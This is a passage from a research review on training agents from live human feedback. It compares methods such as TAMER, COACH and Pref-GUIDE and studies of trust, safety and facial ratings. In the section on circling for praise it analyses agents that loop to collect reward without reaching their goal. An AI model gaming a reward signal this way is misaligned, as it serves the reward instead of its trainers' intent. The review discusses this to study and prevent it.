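Before training their agents, the 50 participants took six short tests. They had to line up a ball with a target by eye, react quickly to a change of colour, predict where a moving ball would go, rotate shapes in their heads, fit shapes together, and recognise a maze from a video of an agent moving through it. People who scored higher overall tended to train better agents (p = 0.001). The tests of rotating shapes and fitting them together were the strongest predictors. The 15 highest scorers also trained better agents than the group as a whole.

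In the game of catching an opponent, trainers with quicker reactions tended to produce better agents. This makes sense if everyone's ratings are corrected for the same delay. According to Ji and Chen, ten consecutive ratings in the recordings cover five seconds, so each covers half a second and the assumed one-second delay spans two ratings. If a trainer takes a second and a half to react, the correction assigns each rating to the step after the one they meant, and in a fast game the opponent may have changed direction by then. Measuring each trainer's delay beforehand might help slower trainers more than choosing faster ones would.

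The other links are harder to explain. Someone who is good at rotating shapes may understand mazes better, but may also play more video games or be more motivated to do well in a study. Six tests and three games also give 18 pairs to compare, and about one would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if none of the links were real. Researchers could try to separate these explanations by having all the trainers rate the same recordings and checking how well each person's ratings predicted whether the agent would reach its target.

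These differences matter if a company wants a car to learn from passengers' feedback, because a car trained by a passenger with poor spatial skills may drive worse, even if the ratings are honest.

### Game scores and later judgments

Knox and Stone, Warnell and colleagues, and the *GUIDE* researchers all judged success by the game's score or by how often the agent reached its target. Knox and Stone also told their trainers to aim for the highest score. These measures can show whether live feedback can train an agent, but not whether trainers would have chosen the resulting agent afterwards. None of the three studies trained a second agent on the same people's judgments of whole episodes. In bowling, such a comparison would also have been too easy, because anyone comparing two finished games can read the scores. A fair test of judgments from memory against live ratings needs a task without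 a visible score, such as a car ride.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) collected live and later judgments from the same people, although it trained no agent. It first reviewed 20 studies in which people's feedback trained robots. Most were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and only one had measured whether people felt safe. In the experiment that followed, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual workshop while a robot carried the crates back and forth. Participants could give the robot a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to rate whether it kept enough distance. About half chose when to give feedback, and the others answered a prompt after every third delivery. After the session, which lasted up to 15 minutes, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

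| | Chose when to respond | Answered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 21 |
| Average number of responses | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share of thumbs-up | 78% | 93% |

People who chose when to respond gave fewer responses than those who were prompted, but their responses matched their later sense of safety more closely. The difference between the groups in the strength of this link was 1.0 in the researchers' statistical model (95 per cent credible interval 0.13 to 1.9), so it could be large or quite small. Prompts did not noticeably increase mental effort.

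Coroiu and colleagues conclude that feedback is better when people choose the moment. But the prompts always came just after the robot had finished a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The robot also stopped automatically before it came too close, so participants could truthfully say it had kept enough distance even if it had made them nervous. Four other people gave no feedback, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. An agent that relied on volunteered feedback would learn nothing from such people, even if they felt unsafe.

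The later questionnaire is also not a neutral standard. If people mainly remember the worst moments, their questionnaire answers will agree better with feedback they volunteered when something alarmed them than with their responses to prompts that missed those moments. Volunteered feedback could then look more accurate because it gives too much weight to the same moments. The researchers could test this by comparing both kinds of feedback with a continuous record of how safe people felt.

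## What human trainers mean by their signals and how long they keep giving them

TAMER assumes that a trainer's approval depends only on the action and the situation. If the agent does the same thing in the same situation an hour later, the trainer should approve again. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that this is often false. Whether people praised or punished a virtual dog for the same step depended on how the dog had behaved before.

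### One step after three histories

Online participants had to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. The researchers told them that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from punishment (such as a mild electric shock) to reward (such as treats), which the researchers coded as −50 to 50. The slider started at 0, "do nothing".

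Each person trained one dog for three episodes. The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance, so the feedback did not affect them. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved as its label described. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared people's responses to its first step.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
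| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Most people rewarded the step if it improved on what the dog had done before and punished it otherwise. The "bad" group differed reliably from the other two groups, which did not differ reliably from each other.

These results rule out the idea that people score each action the same way every time, but the feedback doesn't quite match the advantage either. An alright dog that takes its usual detour does as well as its current policy, so the step has an advantage of 0, yet people gave it −18.3 on average. If feedback followed the advantage, a good dog that starts taking detours would have received the worst response, but it didn't. Perhaps people also compared the step with the shortest route, or were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had achieved nothing. Some of the effect may also come from the label rather than from watching the dog.

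### The trainer in place of the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that a learner should make use of this dependence because it allows three useful ways of teaching. Trainers can praise a good action less as it becomes a habit (*diminishing returns*), respond more strongly to bigger changes (*differential feedback*), and reward a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it later (*policy shaping*). All three follow from the definition of the advantage. Suppose a robot can clear a table by throwing the dishes into the sink (worth 2 to its owner), carrying them one at a time (worth 5) or using a tray (worth 8).

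| Action | Worth | Advantage if the robot nearly always throws | Advantage if it nearly always uses the tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the dishes | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| Carries them one at a time | 5 | +3 | −3 |
| Uses the tray | 8 | +6 | 0 |

As the robot adopts the tray, praise for using it falls from 6 to 0, and feedback for carrying dishes one at a time falls from +3 to −3.

Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), builds on a common family of learning algorithms in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse each turned out than expected. COACH drops the critic and uses the trainer's signal $f$ instead. After action $a$ in state $s$, it changes the numbers $\theta$ that determine the policy by

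$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(s,a)$ is the probability of the action and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. A positive signal moves the policy that way, a negative one moves it the other way, and silence leaves it alone. Dividing by the probability makes up for the fact that the agent tries unlikely actions less often. If the signals equal the advantage on average, the policy improves until no small change would make it better, although a very different policy might still beat it.

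To give such signals, a trainer has to know how the agent usually behaves. In a simple task, people can judge this well. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 37 people trained a virtual dog over eight simulated days. Their daily ratings of its ability correlated with its programmed skill at 0.93 on average. But the dog went from moving at random to making no mistakes on a tiny grid, which is much easier to notice than a car becoming slightly better at merging.

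### How far back a signal reaches

MacGlashan and colleagues tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER spreads each signal over a range of possible delays, whereas COACH assumes a fixed one, here six steps or about 0.2 seconds. That is the fast end of the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds people usually need, so COACH also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions:

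$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}, \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha f e.$$

For ordinary signals of +1 and −1, $\lambda$ was 0.95, so an action's weight halved about every 0.45 seconds. An action taken 0.8 seconds before the button press therefore had about 40 per cent of the weight of one taken 0.2 seconds before it.

The trainer also had a +4 button with $\lambda$ set to 0.9999, which means an action keeps about 70 per cent of its weight after two minutes. The robot learned each behaviour in less than two minutes, so one press could praise nearly everything it had done since training began. The trainer could therefore use the same controller to give feedback on single steps or to judge something close to a whole episode.

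The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, including following a ball and going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. With TAMER it learned only three and tended to forget earlier lessons. In one test with TAMER, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove off after the trainer rewarded it once. TAMER had learned to predict a large reward for staying, so a single small reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the action it follows. The comparison is weak evidence about ordinary trainers because the only trainer was one of the researchers and used the teaching strategies that COACH supports.

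*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a neural network that learned Minecraft tasks from screen images in 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback. Their version, Deep COACH, assumes a feedback delay of one step, which in their setup was just over a second. It stores each stretch of behaviour that ended in a signal and learns from it repeatedly, correcting for how likely the agent now is to take the same actions.

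However, that correction doesn't update the trainer's opinion. If an owner praised the robot for carrying dishes one at a time when it was still throwing them, Deep COACH may replay the praise after the robot has learned to use the tray, when the owner would disapprove of carrying them one at a time. Storing signals saves effort, but signals whose meaning depends on the agent's policy go out of date as the agent learns.

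### When the trainer means something else

A new trainer may not give advantages as feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback: the immediate reward for an action, a 1 or 0 for whether it is the action the trainer wants, and the advantage. They conclude that the original COACH should work for advantages but can settle on a poor policy for the other two, because it ignores the discount factor. For example, suppose an agent can turn right for 10 points or left for 4 points followed by another 10. Left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH learns as if the factor were 1.

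Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies the signal at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback. The original doesn't discount, which does no harm if a passenger considers a jolt in minute 20 as bad as one in minute 1. The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also assumes that an agent can keep earning 1 for correct actions forever. If the task ends at a goal, an agent that gets there in ten correct steps earns at most 10, while one that alternates between right and wrong steps and never arrives earns about 50, even with a discount factor of 0.99. E-COACH did well under all three kinds of feedback in a simulated grid, but this proof doesn't cover tasks that end at a goal.

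### Circling for praise

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), people trained an agent to cross a small maze, and 86.6 per cent of them produced *positive circuits*, loops that earn more praise than punishment. An agent that maximises total praise does best to stay in the loop and never reach the goal.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away. An agent one step from the goal can either enter it or step back and forth forever.

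| Discount factor | Enters the goal, episode ends | Steps back and forth | Enters the goal, then starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | 100 |

When reaching the goal ends the episode, a far-sighted agent puts off reaching it, while a short-sighted agent does not. Knox and Stone found this in the maze and in Mountain Car, where performance was best at low discount factors and fell steeply as the factor approached 1. Factors below 0.9 are rare when a programmer writes the reward, but earlier researchers who trained agents by human reward had mostly chosen factors between 0.7 and 0.9, or 0 in the case of TAMER. Knox and Stone argue that the problem of loops justifies these low factors.

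A discount factor of 0 prevents such loops, but the trainer then has to teach every step. A far-sighted agent could instead learn where the goal is and find its own way there, even if someone blocks the usual route. Knox and Stone therefore also tried a continuous task, in which the agent returned to the start as soon as it reached the goal and kept collecting praise (last column of the table). Agents then generally performed well at every discount factor below 1, including 0.99. Tests on the same training data suggested that far-sighted agents had also learned more about the goal.

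This worked because the maze had only 30 squares and the agent could recalculate every square's value about 40 times per step. In larger tasks, an agent has to concentrate on situations close to its current one. When the researchers imposed this limit, performance dropped even in the continuous task. Such an agent may find a rewarding loop nearby long before it learns what lies beyond the goal.

### Praise as payment or as a message

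Giving a loop a positive total reward is a mistake only if trainers expect the agent to add up its rewards. To test this, Ho and colleagues asked 39 people to train 24 virtual dogs to reach a house along a path without entering the garden. Each dog took a single step, and together the steps covered every possible move. The researchers then added up each person's responses, on a scale from −1 to 1, for a loop that led up the path, through the garden and back to the start. The total averaged 1.2 points and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

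Ninety-two per cent of participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. By their own account, then, a dog that wanted praise should have gone round in circles. Only one person gave feedback that suited a reward-maximising dog. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 17 rewarded any step that kept to the path, even away from the house, which would let a dog earn praise by pacing up and down.

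Ho and colleagues conclude that people use praise mainly to communicate that an action was correct, not to pay for it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, describe a learner that interprets feedback in this way. It asks which target policy $\pi^*$ would best explain the signals $f_i$ so far:

$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

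Suppose a trainer praises 90 per cent of correct steps and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Praising a step once multiplies the odds that it is correct by 4.5, and praising it twice multiplies them by about 20. The learner is soon practically certain that the step is correct. More praise for it then adds almost no information, so the learner has no reason to go in circles to collect it.

In the last of three sets of experiments in that paper, people taught learning programs that treated their feedback either as a reward or as a message. People again showed a strong bias towards using feedback to communicate. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) similarly reports that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as one that hurts.

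These results also show a limit to COACH's idea that trainers' signals are advantages. If signals were exact advantages, an agent could not collect extra reward by moving in a loop, because the state values cancel, as they do in the calculation of regret, and leave only the task's own rewards. A walk through the flowerbeds that ends where it began would therefore get no net reward. On the eighth day of the longer training experiment, the dog took this walk after two perfect days, and 24 of the 37 trainers still gave it a positive total. So trainers compare actions with the agent's recent behaviour, but many also keep signalling "correct" when that behaviour no longer needs correcting.

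### Fewer signals as the session goes on

In the same experiment, the average reward for a correct step shrank from day 3 onwards, although it stayed positive. People had to respond to every step, so missed responses can't explain the decline, but a bored trainer could still choose "do nothing". When trainers can stop pressing keys, a falling rate of feedback is even harder to interpret. MacGlashan and colleagues note that it could mean either fatigue or less need for feedback.

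Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observed the decline in a large study. At a science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario for up to 15 minutes. Among the 498 whose data the researchers kept, key presses became more frequent early in the session and then dropped sharply. Performance also rose and then fell, partly because trainers changed their aims. Once Mario could run to the end of the level, which earned most of the points, some people started teaching him to pick up mushrooms, even though this didn't add to the score.

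An experiment by Knox and others, described by Li and colleagues, suggests that fatigue doesn't fully explain why trainers give less feedback. The researchers programmed an agent to play worse whenever feedback became less frequent, and trainers responded by giving more. Trainers who were simply exhausted would not have done so. But the agent also ended up performing worse, so few owners would want a household robot that used this method.

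Showing trainers how their agent compares with other people's may be a better way to keep them involved. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, people who could see this comparison gave more feedback and trained better agents. At the museum, some visitors saw a leaderboard with the scores of the family or friends training beside them. They seemed to give more feedback in the first 1,000 steps, but the difference was not statistically significant.

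A learner could also try to work out what silence means. Suppose a trainer scolds 80 per cent of mistakes but praises only 30 per cent of correct actions, and otherwise says nothing. Silence then follows 70 per cent of correct actions and 20 per cent of mistakes, so it multiplies the odds that an action was correct by 3.5. If the trainer instead praises 80 per cent of correct actions and scolds 30 per cent of mistakes, silence multiplies the odds of a mistake by 3.5. Loftin and colleagues' SABL method takes such habits into account, and Li and colleagues report that it learned faster than methods that treat feedback as a number.

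SABL assumes that the trainer is watching. If a passenger who usually scolds mistakes has fallen asleep, the car would treat every minute of silence as approval. TAMER and COACH avoid this error by ignoring silence. The car might be able to tell a contented passenger from a sleeping one by asking an occasional question or using a camera to check whether the passenger's eyes are open.

### Reading faces and voices

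Smiling takes less effort than pressing a key, so an agent that could learn from facial expressions might keep learning after its trainer tires of pressing keys. Li and colleagues filmed the museum visitors and trained a neural network to predict whether a visitor had pressed the positive or negative key, using the second of video before each key press and the second after it. They tested the network on people whose videos were not used in training.

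| What visitors experienced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Key presses only | 66% |
| Instruction to use facial expressions as well | 70% |
| Leaderboard | 73% |
| Leaderboard and the instruction | 78% |

Guessing gives about 50 per cent accuracy. The best result came from people who were competing and thought the agent could see their faces. They moved their faces more, so part of the accuracy came from deliberate acting, which takes effort. The 66 per cent in the first row is a fairer figure for spontaneous expressions.

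If a network that reads trainers' faces is right 78 per cent of the time, and its errors are random, an action that should always get +1 gets 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56 on average. At 66 per cent accuracy, it gets only 0.32. The researchers replaced the key presses in the recordings with the network's guesses and retrained the agents. Agents trained on the most accurate guesses scored around 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the actual positive or negative key presses. In the other three groups, agents trained on the guesses did only slightly better than with random feedback.

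Even these results come from an easier task than a system would face in a car or a home, because the network was only given moments when someone had pressed a key. A real system would also have to decide whether an expression is feedback at all, since, as Li and colleagues point out, people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent. Some errors would be systematic, for example if a trainer laughs whenever Mario falls into a pit.

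The evidence for tone of voice is weaker. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, 14 people taught a simulated taxi using only the words "yes" and "no". They believed a program was listening to how they spoke, but another participant was steering the taxi. Thirteen of the 14 said "no" significantly louder than "yes", but that difference is of little use to an agent that can already tell the words apart.

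Volume would be more useful if it showed how good or bad an action was, so the researchers correlated it with each action's advantage. The correlation was significant for three teachers, but it was at most 0.25 in size and ran in the wrong direction for one of them. There was no reliable correlation across the whole group. Because the researchers gave the volume of every "no" a minus sign before calculating the correlations, even the positive ones may partly reflect the choice of word rather than its volume. But they measured advantage against the best possible policy, so the test could have missed a relationship if teachers were reacting to the taxi's recent driving, as the trainers of the virtual dogs did.

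Adding tone to the words helped TAMER choose more correct actions for three of the four teachers whose recordings were complete enough to test. One possible reason is that a louder "no" counts for more, which would partly offset the teachers' more frequent use of "yes".

### Live signals that carry the past

The responses to the virtual dogs are good evidence that live raters judge each moment partly by comparing it with earlier ones. The shifting values in the *GUIDE* recordings may have a similar cause.

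Adding up such signals can give a misleading total. Suppose one car drives four rides at a quality of 8, while another improves from 2 to 4, 6 and 8. If the passenger only reports how each ride compares with the one before, the steady car gets 0, 0 and 0, and the improving car gets 2, 2 and 2. The improving car ends up with a total of 6 and the steady car with 0, although the improving car was never the better of the two. The levels in between cancel, so the total is always the last level minus the first, here 8 − 2, no matter how many rides the improvement takes. A sum of live ratings can therefore fail to reflect duration and depend heavily on the ending, even if the passenger remembers every ride.

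Real trainers seem to judge behavior against both the past and what they want. If they reported only changes, they would have left the slider at 0 when the alright dog repeated its detour. They also have to remember the past, so a passenger who remembers the car's one emergency stop better than its forty smooth minutes may expect little of it and praise ordinary driving. To test this, researchers could show two groups the same earlier mistakes, with the worst one first for one group and last for the other, and then ask both to rate an identical new step live. A simpler precaution during training is to have people rate the same short recording every so often. If their rating changes, their standard has moved, and the researchers can correct for the shift before comparing early signals with late ones.

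## Direct comparisons of live and after-the-fact feedback on the same agent

A trainer's live ratings depend partly on what the agent did earlier, and after-the-fact judgments depend on what the rater remembers. To measure how the two kinds of feedback differ, researchers need the same person to judge the same run both live and afterward. In most of the experiments closest to this design, people report how much they trust a robot.

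### Trust during a run and after it

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, argue that the usual practice of measuring trust only after a run hides changes along the way, makes it hard to see how slowly trust adjusts, and gives too much weight to first and last impressions. In their experiment, people reported changes in their trust at regular intervals, and early drops in the robot's reliability sharply lowered these live ratings.

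Live ratings can have order effects of their own, because a mistake may lower every rating that follows until trust recovers. Suppose a household robot makes one mistake in ten minutes of work. Its owner's trust is normally 8 out of 10, drops to 4 in the minute of the mistake, and then recovers by one point a minute.

| Summary of the live ratings | Mistake in minute 2 | Mistake in minute 10 |
|---|---|---|
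| Mean | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Last rating | 8 | 4 |
| Average of the lowest and last ratings | 6 | 4 |

The robot works equally well in both runs. The mean makes the early mistake look worse, because it had time to affect four ratings, while the other two summaries make the late mistake look worse. Averaging live trust ratings therefore doesn't remove the effect of order, and can reverse it.

Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, nevertheless concluded that the average area under the curve of live ratings is a better measure of what they call trust of entirety than the traditional questionnaire after the experiment. With evenly spaced ratings, that area is close to the mean rating. But they define trust of entirety as a measure that accounts for trust across the whole interaction, which favors a summary of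 all the ratings over one answer at the end.

They also found that trust changes with repeated use before it stabilises, so the better measure depends on the question. Suppose an owner's trust is 3 during a robot's clumsy first week and 8 during its reliable second week. The mean of 5.5 summarises the two weeks, but 8 better predicts whether the owner will let the robot carry the wine glasses tomorrow.

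A trust rating can also depend as much on the person as on the robot. In Desai, Medvedev and colleagues' *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), the robot became unreliable at different points of a run, which affected people's trust and how they assessed their own performance. People tied their trust more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who rescues a failing robot might therefore trust it more than its driving deserves, and training an agent on that rating would reward the failure.

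Asking people about trust during a run interrupts their work. *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes* describes a search by Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues for behaviour that could reveal a drop in trust without the need to ask. They looked through data from an existing experiment for measures that made intuitive sense and agreed with the trust people reported after the run, and found two promising ones. Requiring agreement with later reports is a problem if people forget what happened during the run, because a measure that accurately detected a brief loss of trust would then be rejected.

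### Waiting for the outcome

A trust slider that people can move at any time should show which events change their trust. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave such a slider to 65 people, most of them recruited on a university campus, who directed a robot arm in a simulated space station. Each person completed ten trials, and in each trial the arm placed four coloured blocks on a rack. An algorithm called Gamma always placed the blocks correctly, while one called Echo misplaced them half the time. The screen showed which algorithm was in control.

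The researchers modelled when people moved the slider, not how far. Their model estimates the chance that someone who has not yet rated a placement will do so at time $t$:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_0 \exp\big(\beta_1 \cdot \text{success} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{trust} + \eta \cdot \text{placed}(t)\big).$$

Here $\text{placed}(t)$ is 0 until the block is on the rack and 1 afterwards. If $\eta$ were 1.6, for example, people would be about five times as likely to rate at any given moment once the block was in place. The robot's progress through the task affected the timing of ratings much more than whether the placement succeeded or how much the person trusted the robot, both of which had little effect. In answers to open questions at the end, people also said they had been reacting to the robot's performance or the outcome.

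People could give feedback while the agent acted, but they used it to judge a finished piece of work, like the bowling trainers who waited to see how many pins fell.

This can distort the area under the trust curve, because the slider stayed where people left it. Suppose someone trusts Gamma at 90 and Echo at 30, but waits for three placements in each trial before moving the slider. If Echo follows a Gamma trial, the slider stands at 90 for three grasps and at 30 for one, so Echo averages 75. If Gamma then returns, it averages 45. Echo, the unreliable algorithm, would score higher than Gamma, the reliable one, even though every rating was honest. Using only the last reading of each trial would avoid the error.

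Few researchers have compared live feedback on an agent with later answers from the same people. The crate-sorting experiment did so for people's sense of safety. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) provides recordings that would allow a larger test. In the recordings, 72 people each played six games of *Space Invaders* with Nao, a small humanoid robot, and pressed keys to give it feedback so that it could become a better teammate. They also answered survey questions after every two games, producing 216 surveys that can be compared with complete logs of key presses. A researcher could check whether the average, worst or last feedback in each pair of games best predicts the survey answers.

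Candon and colleagues analysed people's facial expressions instead. Players reacted more expressively when the robot crossed over to help them in games 3 and 4 than in games 5 and 6. The researchers suggest that people become less reactive over time, which would make late reactions look milder than early ones to an agent that learns from facial expressions. But the robot also changed its strategy. In the last two games it crossed over only once, after clearing its own side, and players may have found this less exciting. In a second set of recordings, a robot photographed 40 people, whose expressions also became slightly weaker over its 24 actions but stronger within each series of four actions before a photograph.

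### Turning live scores into comparisons

People's standards can also change during a session. Ji and Chen looked for signs of this in the recordings from *GUIDE*, whose trainers rated agents by hovering a pointer. They used a neural network to group short clips of the agents' behaviour by visual similarity. Similar clips often had very different scores, and so did near-identical clips taken at least 100 steps apart.

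Ji and Chen explain this by a shift in expectations, for example from praising any exploration to expecting the agent to head for its target. Their plots are consistent with that but don't show whether scores for the same behaviour fell over time, and careless scoring could produce similar plots. Some of the differences may also be justified, because walking down a maze corridor is sensible the first time but pointless the third, and a clip of only three consecutive images doesn't show which it is.

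Their method, *Pref-GUIDE*, avoids comparing scores from different parts of the session:

1. It takes ten consecutive clips and their scores, which cover five seconds.
2. It compares each clip with every other clip in this window, 45 pairs in all, and marks the one with the higher score as preferred.
3. If two scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scoring range, it records a tie. On a scale from −1 to 1, that means a difference of less than 0.1.
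4. It repeats this along the recording and fits a reward model to all the comparisons.

This can help when a trainer becomes stricter. Suppose a trainer always prefers turning to standing still, but gives them 0.6 and 0.2 early on and −0.2 and −0.6 later. The agent mostly stands still at first and mostly turns later.

| Behaviour | Early scores | Late scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 1 × 0.6 | 9 × −0.2 | −0.12 |
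| Standing still | 9 × 0.2 | 1 × −0.6 | 0.12 |

A model that predicts the raw scores would learn that standing still is better than turning, although the trainer never thought so. Any comparison within a short window would favour turning.

The drawback is that comparisons within a short window can't show how good or bad a long stretch was. If an agent spends a minute in a dead end while the trainer holds the pointer at −0.8, every comparison within that minute is a tie, just as it would be at 0.8. The difference appears only in the seconds just before and after the dead end. *Pref-GUIDE* also doesn't correct for the delay in people's reactions, so a score meant for an earlier clip can still determine the result of a comparison.

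The method also adds no new information from the trainer. A ten-minute session contains about 1,200 scores. Comparing each one with the nine that follow it gives almost 10,800 pairs, but one careless movement of the pointer can affect dozens of them.

### Fifty raters, separately and together

Ji and Chen tested how the method performs after the trainer leaves. The agents had already trained with live feedback for five minutes in the bowling game or ten minutes in the two maze games. They then continued training for another 15 or 50 minutes with a reward model in place of the trainer. In *GUIDE*, that model predicts raw scores.

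When each agent used a model fitted to its own trainer's comparisons, the result depended on the trainers. *Pref-GUIDE* beat *GUIDE* in all three games among the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, but among all 50 it did slightly worse than *GUIDE* in the maze with the hidden treasure. A comparison keeps the direction of a difference but not its size, so a trainer whose pointer wanders by more than 0.1 produces many definite but meaningless preferences. The 5 per cent limit was the same for everyone, and Ji and Chen suggest that a warm-up session could help set it for each person.

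Their second version pools the raters by having each of the 50 reward models vote on which clip in a pair is better. The share of votes becomes the new label, so close votes count as uncertain. This version worked well with both groups of trainers, and in the two maze games it beat the hand-written reward formula that *GUIDE* had treated as an upper limit. Fitting a single model to everybody's comparisons instead worked better in bowling but not in the mazes.

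Ji and Chen's count of the votes doesn't clearly support their belief that voting filters out the noise from less consistent raters. The 15 highest scorers on the tests supplied 29.9 to 31.0 per cent of the winning votes, and the 15 lowest scorers supplied 29.0 to 30.0 per cent. Each group made up 30 per cent of the raters. If the lowest scorers had mainly added noise, they should have been on the losing side more often. Perhaps everyone's models contain errors, and one person's errors have little to do with another's.

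Pooling feedback also makes most sense when everyone wants the same thing, as when an agent is looking for treasure. If 30 of 50 passengers like brisk driving and 20 like gentle driving, a car trained on the majority vote would suit the 30, but the other 20 would be better off with a noisier model trained only on their own feedback.

These results support converting live scores into comparisons. They do not show that judgments after an episode are better than live ones, because the software calculated every comparison from live scores, and nobody watched two complete episodes and chose between them. To test whether later judgments are better, researchers could show the same trainers pairs of finished episodes from the recordings, fit a second reward model to their choices, and let agents continue training with each model.

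### The moments before a correction

A person who stops a robot and redirects it gives live feedback without rating anything. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tried to infer from such interventions how people had judged the preceding moments. They used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. A neural network assigned a value to each moment based on features of the arm's motion, such as its distance from the goal and how closely it followed the path people would probably expect.

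The researchers compared two assumptions about what happens to this value before someone steps in. Under the first, it declines steadily, so that

$$V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1})$$

for every moment $t$ before the intervention. Under the second, which they based on the peak-end rule, the value rises to a peak and then drops until the person intervenes. They then tested how well each version could infer the arm's intended goal and predict how many seconds remained before the intervention.

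| Error (lower is better) | Steady decline | Peak, then drop |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the goal (0 is a perfect match) | 0.159 ± 0.027 | 0.239 ± 0.064 |
| Predicting the time of the intervention | 0.94 ± 0.03 seconds | 1.11 ± 0.03 seconds |

The steady-decline version did better in both tests. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap slightly for inferring the goal but not for predicting when people would step in, where its advantage is about a sixth of a second. Shuffling the values made both versions worse at predicting when people would step in, so the order of the values also mattered.

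None of this is strong evidence against the peak-end rule, because "peak" in the model means the best moment before things go wrong, while in the rule it means the most intense moment, which is probably the worst one for someone about to stop a robot. If the value declines steadily from 8 to 2, the worst moment is also the last, so the rule's peak and end are both 2. The same person could experience a steady decline and still judge the run afterwards by its peak and end.

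The people in this study also gave no overall judgment, so a model of memory had no such judgment to explain. Every run in the data led to a correction, so the data exclude runs that looked bad for a moment and then recovered. The second version had a harder task because it had to estimate when the peak occurred as well as learn the values. Some of its extra error may come from getting that time wrong.

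Wang and Fitzgerald cite the idea that people monitor an action continuously and intervene once its deviations have added up, so the timing of an intervention may not reflect a single moment. Suppose someone stops a robot arm when its total deviation reaches 5 units. They would stop it after five seconds if it drifts by 1 unit per second, but immediately if it swerves by 5 units. A learner that attributes each intervention only to the final second would rate the slow drift as bad as the swerve.

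What people did after stepping in was more useful for inferring the goal. Comparing the corrected path point by point with the robot's planned path reduced the error to 0.073. But this comparison involves a prediction, because the robot never carried out the rest of its plan and people were replacing what they thought it was about to do.

### Judging a replay

A replay seems to combine the advantages of both kinds of feedback, because people can judge single steps and also rewatch moments they have forgotten. How well this works depends partly on who does the labelling.

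Outside observers have no memory of the episode to distort their ratings, but they have to guess what the participant felt. For *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (2024), annotators rated how much people were enjoying conversations with a robot, turn by turn, and then looked for the largest gaps between their ratings and the participants' own reports. Three annotators gave the same turn a 5, a 1 and a 2, so the average of 2.7 would not represent any of their views. They disagreed because so much was happening in the turn that the rating depended on which part of the behaviour each annotator considered most important.

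People who label their own sessions know what they were thinking, if they remember it. *Attune* (2026), a tool for robot operators who label shifts in their own attention, asks them to rate how confident they are in each label and how clearly they remember the moment. Researchers who study ratings of an agent could ask the same questions to check whether peak-end effects are stronger for moments that people remember poorly. The tool also suggests labels based on an operator's earlier ones, and the operator can accept, revise or discard each suggestion. This saves work, but people may accept a plausible suggestion about a moment they no longer remember.

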